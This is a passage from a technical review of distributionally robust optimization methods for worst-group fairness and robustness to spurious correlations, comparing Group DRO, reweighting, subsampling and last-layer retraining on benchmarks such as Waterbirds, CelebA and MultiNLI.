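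Mislabeled examples and other outliers are a related difficulty, because they also have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of outliers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 67.3% with chi-square DRO, which also fluctuated widely during training. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 examples that a series of ERM models fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, ERM's performance fell slightly and DRO's fell a great deal.

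Their own method, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, where they scored 16 overlapping groups, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 53.9%. Chi-square DRO reached 67.8%, and DORO raised that to 68.3%. The gain was larger for the CVaR version, from 66.4% to 72.2%. Zhai and colleagues regard this as a positive answer to the open question, but there are reasons for caution:

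- The filter goes by loss alone. A real group that is small enough and badly enough served would go out with the mislabeled examples.
- They chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. None of the label-free ways of choosing that they tried was satisfactory.
- The best value of $a$ on CelebA was about 0.25, although the smallest group had a share of about 0.008. The theory therefore gives little help in setting the one number the method asks for.

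*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data.

### Narrowing the worst case

Researchers often describe the inner maximum in DRO as an adversary who reweights the data to maximize the model's loss. In a chi-square ball, this adversary can give extra weight to individual examples that share nothing but a high loss. Members of a real group usually have more in common, so a natural response is to allow only weightings that follow some pattern.

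In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) make the adversary a second model that weights each example based on its features and label. The two models train in turn, the main model to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it. On small datasets a linear adversary worked best. It can raise the weight of a region, such as positive examples with a low value of some feature, but it can't single out scattered mistakes.

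They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC among groups defined by race or sex. For DRO, it uses the better of the two settings they tried.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO | Adversarially reweighted learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
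| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Lahoti and colleagues tuned all of these without group labels, which makes the comparison more realistic than one that relies on labeled validation data. Their method gained about one point over ERM on two datasets and lost 1.6 points on COMPAS. They suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels, and they also found that a linear model could predict race from the other data there with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. The method offers no guarantee for a group whose members can't be identified from the data. Wrong labels also reduce its accuracy. On Adult, it did about as well as DRO until a fifth of the labels were wrong, which was the share for which they had set DRO's $a$. Beyond that point, DRO's performance fell much further.

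Duchi and colleagues instead let the adversary change how common each kind of input is, but not how likely each label is for a given input, so their method guards against covariate shift within the data. The objective then depends on each input's expected loss over its possible labels, so an example with a high loss only because of a noisy label is no longer treated as part of a minority.

Their toy example fits a line through the origin to two groups. The minority, 15% of the data, lies to the left of zero and has no noise, while the majority lies to the right and is very noisy. ERM fits the majority, with an average loss of 1 for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. Ordinary DRO puts most of its weight on majority points that happen to be far from the line. The restricted version, which they call marginal DRO, gives weight to inputs with high expected loss and finds a line that suits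 both groups better.

Estimating an expected loss for each input is hard when every input has only one label. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly between similar inputs, so marginal DRO can in effect average losses over neighbors. The theoretical guarantee is weak when inputs have many features. With 50 features, halving the error bound would take about $2^{51}$ times as much data. But in simulations with 50 features, marginal DRO beat both ERM and ordinary DRO once it had more than about 1,000 examples. Marginal DRO also did better on a task with real repeated labels, in which 13 people rated the similarity of pairs of words. ERM's predictions were close to random on the worst 5% of pairs. Ordinary DRO cut this worst-case error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

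The assumption that inputs relate to labels in the same way for everyone is reasonable when human annotators produce the label from the input alone. It is doubtful for outcomes such as reoffending, because income or location may influence whether someone reoffends, differ between racial groups and be missing from the data. For such cases, Duchi and colleagues add a limit on how much the missing variables can affect the outcome. When the limit is zero, the method is marginal DRO. As the limit grows, the method becomes ordinary DRO, which is sensitive to noise.

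### Other kinds of feedback

A model can change its own data by causing users to leave, but also in other ways. For example, credit applicants may change their behavior to suit the lender's model. Performative prediction studies models whose use shifts the distribution of the data they are applied to. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) treats retention that depends on the model as one type of this shift.

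Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that repeated DRO converges to a stable model if the objective is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only mildly to each change in the model. They infer that the stable model should be fair, but the theorem covers only convergence. Their evidence on fairness comes from synthetic data with an 80/20 split between majority and minority, in which no linear classifier fits both groups well. After 30 rounds, ERM classified 54% of the minority correctly and DRO 66% to 67%. Majority accuracy was about 90% under ERM and between 69% and 74% under DRO. Overall accuracy was 11 to 15 points lower under DRO, a large loss for a minority gain of 12 or 13 points.

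### Uses the method was not meant for

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their approach is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans, criminality or admissions. DRO protects whichever examples have high losses, and these may not come from a group that has suffered discrimination. They also regard fairness as fundamentally a question of causes, which a method based only on observed losses can address only in limited ways. They had in mind uses like speech recognition and text prediction, which are easier cases because a high loss there usually means that the product works badly for someone.

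Much of the later research still uses the kinds of data they warned about. Lahoti and colleagues test on law school admissions and reoffending, Zhai and colleagues on reoffending, and Peet-Pare and colleagues on credit. These are standard benchmarks rather than deployed systems, but good results on them would not answer the objection. Lahoti and colleagues also point out that in a real application without demographic data, it is hard to tell whether such a method has worked.

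Leaving race or sex out of the data does not remove bias, because features such as location can stand in for the missing attribute, as the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains. Recent methods try to use such features to recover some information about the groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns both a division of the data into groups and a separate classifier for each group, so its success depends on how well the learned groups match the real ones. *Grad2Fair* (2026), a method for graph data, looks for signs of the unknown attribute in the training gradients. It reports much fairer results than FairGKD, an earlier label-free method, and criticizes existing approaches for relying on inaccurate guesses about demographics.

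*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the sensitive attributes themselves to discover subgroups, then applies DRO to protect the worst-off. The models that predict outcomes within each subgroup use only the other features. This could suit an organization that holds demographic data but wants to keep it out of those predictions. It doesn't help a service that never collected such data.

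## 2019 to 2020: training neural networks for the worst group

Developers who do have group labels can train on the worst group directly, and in 2019 several teams tried this. Hu and colleagues, who had earlier let only the proportions of known categories change, had already recommended grouping data by class, by subcategory or by the time and place of collection. They reasoned that data collected in the same circumstances would probably become more or less common together.

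### Phones and topics as groups

In federated learning, a company trains one model on data kept on many separate devices, such as phones. Training usually weights each phone by how much data it supplies, which can depend on chance, such as whether the phone was charging or online. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) instead minimized the loss on the worst mixture of the devices' distributions. They presented this objective as both protection against a mismatch between training and use and a kind of fairness, which they called "good-intent fairness." They published both motivations about nine months before Group DRO was applied to large image and language networks. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still assumes an unknown mixture of clients.

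Mohri and colleagues give a small example in which average training does worse than it needs to, however much data there is. One client's labels are always 1, the other's are 0 or 1 at random, and the model outputs a single probability of a 1. Training on an equal mix of the two gives a probability of 75%, with a loss of 0.29 for the predictable client and 0.84 for the random one. Worst-case training gives 50% and a loss of 0.69 for both. This lowers the worst loss by about 0.14 but more than doubles the predictable client's loss, which illustrates the problem with groups whose labels are hard for any model to predict.

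Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) met the same difficulty with text in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews, but one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. They automatically sorted sentences into ten topics and trained on the topics with the highest loss, after subtracting an estimate of each topic's difficulty. This lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, about half of the increase. Without topics, the worst case could consist entirely of garbled sentences and perplexity passed 80, while without the subtraction, training concentrated almost entirely on news.

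Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang then worked with Koh on classifiers, where the groups came from prior knowledge of a spurious correlation.

### Three datasets with a misleading attribute

In all three datasets, each group combines a label with a value of an attribute that is spuriously correlated with it. The training algorithm uses the group of every example, but the finished model doesn't take it as input. A hair-color classifier, for example, has to predict a blond man's hair color from the photograph alone and can't apply a separate rule based on his group.

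For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used oceans and lakes as the water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as the land ones. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. An ERM model had an average error rate of 3%, which in Sagawa and colleagues' breakdown by group conceals a very uneven record:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
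| Waterbirds | 5% | 40% |
| Landbirds | 21% | 0.4% |

In CelebA, the attribute that goes with hair color is gender. The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences, and the words "nobody," "no," "never" and "nothing" appear unusually often in contradictions. The three labels, each with or without such a word, make six groups. The smallest has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples and contains pairs in which the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' examples, the first sentence describes a moment of silence and the second describes a short period in which "no one spoke." A model that relies on the "no" will classify this pair as a contradiction.

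The group attribute is demographic in CelebA and background scenery in Waterbirds, but the training algorithm treats them the same way because it receives only a group number with each example. The same result can therefore be described in terms of fairness or robustness. If a new model does better on blond men, one researcher can call it fairer to them and another can call it less reliant on a spurious correlation.

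The choice of groups also brings group DRO closer to parity criteria. The share of blond men whom the model labels blond is its true positive rate for men, which some parity criteria require to equal the rate for women. Group DRO raises the lowest group rate without requiring the rates to match. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues treat worst-group accuracy as a definition of fairness. They use the same four CelebA groups, but their model predicts gender, with hair color as the attribute.

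### The algorithm step by step

The objective is the one derived earlier, $\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. The algorithm keeps two sets of numbers, the model's parameters $\theta$ and a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups, and adjusts both as it goes. In the version Sagawa and colleagues analyze, each step has four parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
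2. Raise the group's weight exponentially with the loss on that example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\,\exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the parameters to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set how fast the weights and the parameters change. In practice, the researchers used small batches of examples instead of single ones.

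The one-number model from the discussion of disparity amplification illustrates the arithmetic. The best answer is $-1$ for group A and $+1$ for group B, and the loss is the squared distance from that answer. If A supplies 90% of the data, ERM gives $\theta=-0.8$, where A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 3.24. Suppose Group DRO starts from there with equal group weights, $\eta_q=0.2$ and $\eta_\theta=0.1$, and draws B, then A, then B.

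| Step | Group drawn | Its loss | Weight of A | Weight of B | New $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| 1 | B | 3.24 | 0.34 | 0.66 | −0.56 |
| 2 | A | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.59 |
| 3 | B | 2.54 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.35 |

In step 1, B's weight is multiplied by $e^{0.2\times3.24}$, or about 1.91, and rises from 0.5 to 0.96. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.46, gives 0.66 for B and 0.34 for A. The slope of B's loss is $-3.6$, so $\theta$ rises by $0.1\times0.66\times3.6$, or 0.24. Step 2 barely changes anything because A's loss and its slope are both small. After step 3, B's loss has fallen to 1.83 and A's has risen to 0.42.

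The DRO solution is $\theta=0$, where both groups have a loss of 1. The algorithm tends to overshoot it because B still has most of the weight when the losses become equal. A then becomes the worse-off group, its weight grows, and $\theta$ moves back. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of $\theta$ over all steps. If the loss is convex, the gap between that average model's worst-group loss and the best possible one has a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows with the number of groups.

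Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works on them is experimental. Sagawa and colleagues found the algorithm stable, and it increased running time by less than 5%. The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues moved all the weight to the worst topics at each step and was sometimes unstable.

If $\eta_q$ were zero, the weights would never change and the algorithm would sample every group equally often, which is a standard form of reweighting. Anything Group DRO adds to reweighting must therefore come from the changing weights.

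### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues applied the algorithm to ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language network, both already trained on other data. They first trained with ordinary settings until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The ERM models had average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracies of only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was also 41.1% on CelebA, and 66.4% on MultiNLI.

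The reason lies in the difference between training loss and test loss. For each group,

$$\text{test loss}_g=\text{training loss}_g+\delta_g,$$

where $\delta_g$ is the generalization gap, the extra loss on examples the model has not seen. Group DRO acts only on the training loss. If a network fits every training example, all the group training losses are close to zero, so their maximum and their average are close to zero too, and the same model is nearly optimal for both objectives. A large weight makes no difference either, since it multiplies a gradient that has almost vanished. The ERM models already classified at least 99.9% of the worst training group correctly. They failed on blond men in the test set because what they had learned about the blond men in the training set did not carry over.

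The paper reports an exception on Waterbirds but doesn't discuss it. With ordinary settings, Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy and ERM reached 60.0%, even though both models fitted the training data perfectly. Many different networks can fit the same data perfectly, and the argument about zero loss shows only that both objectives score them equally. Group DRO may have reached a better network because it took a different path during training.

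The remedy was regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, so that larger parameter values increase the loss. The researchers raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other form, early stopping, ends training sooner. For the image networks, they stopped after one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

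| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularization made ERM worse on the image datasets and Group DRO much better. A network that can't fit every training example makes some errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall in. ERM leaves them in the rarest group, where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7% even on the training data, while Group DRO's was 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the generalization gaps, so Group DRO kept most of its training accuracy on the test set.

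The contrast between 84.6% and 21.3% isolates the effect of the objective, but it exaggerates the practical benefit, because nobody who wanted a good ERM model would train it with that penalty. Compared with ERM's ordinary 60.0%, the gain on Waterbirds is about 25 points, which is still large. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.3% to 96.6%.

In these results, strong regularization mattered a great deal for performance on the worst group. It had seemed unnecessary to researchers because large networks could fit their training data perfectly and still do well on average. Which form of regularization worked depended on the network. Stronger penalties did not help BERT, and only early stopping worked on MultiNLI.

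### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on the test set than in training. For the largest group, the drop was 1.0 point. Equal training losses would therefore still lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its training loss:

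$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the average loss on the group's training examples, $n_g$ is the number of those examples, and $C$ is a constant that developers tune. The square root comes from the general form of statistical bounds on the gap between a model's performance on a sample and on the population.

With $C=2$, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land, but would add only 0.03 for a group of 3,500. If both groups are tied for the worst adjusted loss, the small group's actual training loss is 0.23 lower. The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient and affects training only by shifting weight toward small groups. In ERM it would be a constant with no effect on training.

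On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it added only 1.1 points, because the penalty had already made the gaps fairly similar across groups. The adjustment overcorrects when $C$ is too large. At $C=4$, the small Waterbirds groups did better, but large ones such as landbirds on land did worse.

### Comparison with reweighting

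A simpler method would be to fix the group weights in advance. Suitable weights always exist if the losses are convex, but Sagawa and colleagues give an example with non-convex losses and two training points where none exist.

A simplified version of their example has three candidate models. One has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, another has the reverse, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. DRO chooses the compromise, with a worst-case loss of 0.6. Under any fixed weights, the compromise has a weighted average loss of 0.6, while the better of the other two has at most 0.5. Reweighting therefore always chooses one of those two, with a worst-case loss of 1. This could not happen if the losses were convex, because a model halfway between those two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points.

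This proves that reweighting can fail, but not that it usually does. To find out how much the choice of method matters, the researchers compared Group DRO with sampling every group equally often. They tuned each method for the best worst-group accuracy on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings). Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
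|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 97.0% | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 94.9% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 82.8% | 64.8% / 81.2% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, reweighting alone produced most of the improvement over ERM, 24 of 28 points on Waterbirds and about 36 of 41 on CelebA. Group DRO's further lead is not very certain, at $3.4\pm1.7$ points on Waterbirds and $5.6\pm3.6$ on CelebA. These ranges come from the paper's standard deviations, which reflect the limited number of test examples but not variation between training runs. The Group DRO models could also use the group-size adjustment, which may account for their whole lead on Waterbirds. Without it, Group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.0% there in the earlier experiments, both below reweighting's 88.0%. Those experiments involved less tuning, so the comparison is only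 suggestive.

MultiNLI provides stronger evidence for Group DRO. Reweighting did slightly worse than ERM there, apparently because it emphasized the rarest group too much and neglected the others. A rare group isn't necessarily the hardest one, and Group DRO can account for this because it bases its weights on each group's loss. Its lead of about 13 points over reweighting is also far too large to be sampling noise from the test set. But MultiNLI is only one of three datasets, and later researchers matched Group DRO on these benchmarks with simpler methods.

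### Labels for tuning and imperfect groups

These experiments used group labels both for training and for choosing settings. Choosing settings was unusually easy for Waterbirds because the researchers controlled the backgrounds. They built a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. If they had kept the training proportions, it would have held only about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would have changed the accuracy on that group by 7 points. They acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder and noisier in a typical application.

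The groups don't have to be exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four attributes unrelated to the spurious correlation, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is a close stand-in for gender among celebrities, so the result is weak evidence about cases where developers don't know which attribute matters.

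### One number with two readings

The proof of the formal link between fairness and robustness left open whether a training algorithm could find a good solution for a large neural network. These experiments indicate that one can, given enough regularization, whether the groups are defined by a demographic attribute or by an image background.

These results provide much less evidence about whether one method improves both fairness and robustness in practice. The models were tested on the same groups they were trained on, and each model's worst-group accuracy measured both its fairness and its robustness, so the two measures could not have differed.

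CelebA is also a weak test of fairness alone, because predicting the wrong hair color harms nobody. Its groups combine hair color with gender, so a model could do badly on blond men and still be more accurate for men overall than for women. Waterbirds has a similar limit as a test of robustness, since the pairing of birds with backgrounds changes but the kinds of background stay the same.

Sagawa and colleagues leave shifts beyond the chosen groups to future work, but they argue that known groups can describe many real shifts, such as differences between batches of biological samples or between patient populations. Among this early work, Oren and colleagues tested furthest outside the training data. They trained language models on restaurant reviews and news, then tested them on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Training on the worst topics lowered perplexity by 4 points. This is some evidence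 of robustness to a new source, although hotel reviews have a lot in common with restaurant reviews, and the experiment did not measure how well the models served different groups of people.

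## 2020 to 2026: what produced the gains on spurious correlations

In the 2019 experiments, sampling every group equally often was enough to produce most of the improvement on the two image datasets, and Group DRO did not improve CelebA networks that fitted all their training data. Later researchers therefore asked how much of the gain came from the worst-case objective. Some worked out why extra weight has so little effect on large networks, and others tried to match Group DRO with simpler methods.

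### Why the weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weightings. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

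The reason lies in the usual loss for classifiers, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its scores by a larger and larger factor $c$. An example with weight $q$ then contributes about

$$q\,e^{-cm}=e^{-c\left(m-\frac{\ln q}{c}\right)},$$

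so the weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln q/c$. For a weight of 256, $\ln q$ is about 5.5. The shift is 0.55 when $c$ is 10 and only 0.055 when $c$ is 100. In the limit, the boundary depends only on where the nearest examples are, whatever their weights. Earlier theorems had established this for linear models, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account for deep ones.

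This also explains why regularization mattered so much in 2019. A penalty on large parameters keeps $c$ from growing, so the weights still have some influence. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit $c$, did not help. Early stopping works because the weights' effect takes time to fade. BERT usually trains for three or four passes on a new task, but its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

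Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that group DRO has the same problem in some settings, even though it changes its weights during training. One such setting is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights affect the multiples, but the total change to the parameters is always a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination makes the model fit all the data.

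Suppose a linear model is trained on the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with labels $1$ and $-1$. If its parameters start at zero, they always have the form $(a,b,a+b)$, and the only parameters of that form that fit both labels are $(1,-1,0)$. Other parameters, such as $(0,-2,1)$, also fit both labels, but training from zero can't reach them, however the examples are weighted. When Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six handwritten digits, ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all arrived at the same parameters.

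"Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM" extends to very wide networks the result that reweighting leads to nearly the same model as ERM. It also shows that adding a penalty too weak to raise the training loss noticeably doesn't change this. The title is too broad for the networks people actually use, because the proofs assume very long training without early stopping, and networks so wide that training barely changes their features. In 2019, Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though both networks fitted every training example. Batch normalization, a rescaling step inside those networks, may be one reason. Byrd and Lipton found that weighting the training examples kept some effect in networks with batch normalization, but lost it when they removed that step.

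### Memorizing the minority

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) examined why large networks don't learn a solution that works well for every group, even if the weights make no difference. They gave each CelebA group the same total weight and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network had a worst-group error rate of 25.6% on test images. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average error was lower.

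Their explanation depends on how many examples a network has to memorize, meaning fit through quirks that don't help with any other example. Suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of 3,000 photographs, while the bird's own features are noisier and point to the right label in only 84%. A network that relies on the background has to memorize 300 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize 480. Memorizing requires larger parameters, and training favors solutions with small ones, so a large network will tend to rely on the background. With equal groups, the background would leave 1,500 exceptions, so relying on the bird would require less memorization. A small network can't memorize hundreds of exceptions, so it has to use the bird if the minority has enough weight in the loss.

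Sagawa and colleagues proved that a linear model's worst-group error is at least two thirds when it has enough noise features to memorize training examples, and can be below a quarter when it doesn't. The theorem applies only when the majority groups make up at least 99.95% of the data, but in their simulations memorization also raised worst-group error at 90%.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. ERM's use of such features may therefore be consistent with its objective of minimizing average loss.

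By the memorization argument, discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size should help. Unlike weighting, this reduces the number of examples that a network would have to memorize if it used the right feature. On CelebA, discarding them left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network trained on all the data.

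### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this more broadly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran every combination five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as female, Black or Muslim. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

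| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On three of the four datasets, there was no statistically significant difference between the methods that use group labels. On Waterbirds, subsampling used 56 images per group, or 224 in all, and did as well as Group DRO with 4,795, while training about seven times faster.

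In the 2019 comparison, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, also after tuning for the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues searched more settings, including learning rate and batch size, which probably explains much of ERM's improvement. Some of Group DRO's original lead therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

MultiNLI is the exception again. Group DRO led the next-best method by 8.4 points, and a similar lead in 2019 makes this result hard to dismiss. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO does better here because negation words appear in only a small proportion of the sentence pairs, so the model has to learn other features. Balancing removes the spurious correlation, but equal groups would leave only about 9,100 of 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can make a smaller correction when the problem is mild. Its changing weights do seem to help when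 a spurious correlation affects only a small part of the data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing still requires training a whole network specifically for robustness. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is often unnecessary, because an ordinary ERM network already has the features it needs.

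A network trained with ERM on a version of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain gray. Another network, trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, scored 38.4% on the usual images and 94% on gray, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. The networks could recognize the birds, but their final decision gave too much weight to the background.

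That decision happens in the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features. The remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces the last layer with one trained on a small set of examples with groups of equal size, and keeps the rest of the network. In the experiments, those examples came from the validation data. The Group DRO figures below come from that method's original evaluations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
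|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining needs no group labels in the main training set and has one setting to tune. On MultiNLI it closed most of the gap that balancing had left. It has an advantage on Waterbirds because it trains the new layer on that dataset's specially balanced validation set.

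ERM doesn't always learn the right features. A theorem in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a two-layer network that quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the other feature. The networks in the Waterbirds tests were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so they had probably already learned many features useful for recognizing birds.

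Kirichenko and colleagues tested how strong a spurious correlation could be before training a new last layer stopped working, using networks that had not been pretrained. Each image had an easy digit on top and a harder picture below, which determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer could classify the picture almost as well as possible. When the digit matched every time, this still worked if the pictures were digits or clothes, but not if they were cars and trucks.

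*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different methods learn. ERM's features were highly competitive with those from methods designed for group robustness. Architecture and pretraining greatly affected the features, and strong regularization was not necessary for learning good features. The strong regularization used in 2019 may therefore have changed how networks used their features more than which features they learned.

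### Choosing a model without group labels

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) is designed for developers who have group labels for at most a small validation set. It first trains an ERM model briefly, on the assumption that this model will rely on the spurious feature and so misclassify mostly minority examples. It then trains a second model on data in which each misclassified example appears many times.

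"Just Train Twice" reported worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. But when Idrissi and colleagues reran the method on four datasets, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, against 73.5% for ERM. Giving each class equal weight, which also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%.

All these figures depend on group labels in the validation data, because the researchers used worst-group accuracy on that data to choose the settings and the stopping point. Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each method lost when they used average accuracy instead. The last column subtracts that loss.

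| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Choosing ERM models by their worst-group performance added 15.6 points, while switching from ERM to Group DRO added 7.0. On these benchmarks, the max-min objective therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one. Without group labels for model selection, Just Train Twice fell below ERM. Missing validation labels are less of a problem for Group DRO in practice, since anyone who can label the groups in the training set can presumably label a validation set too.

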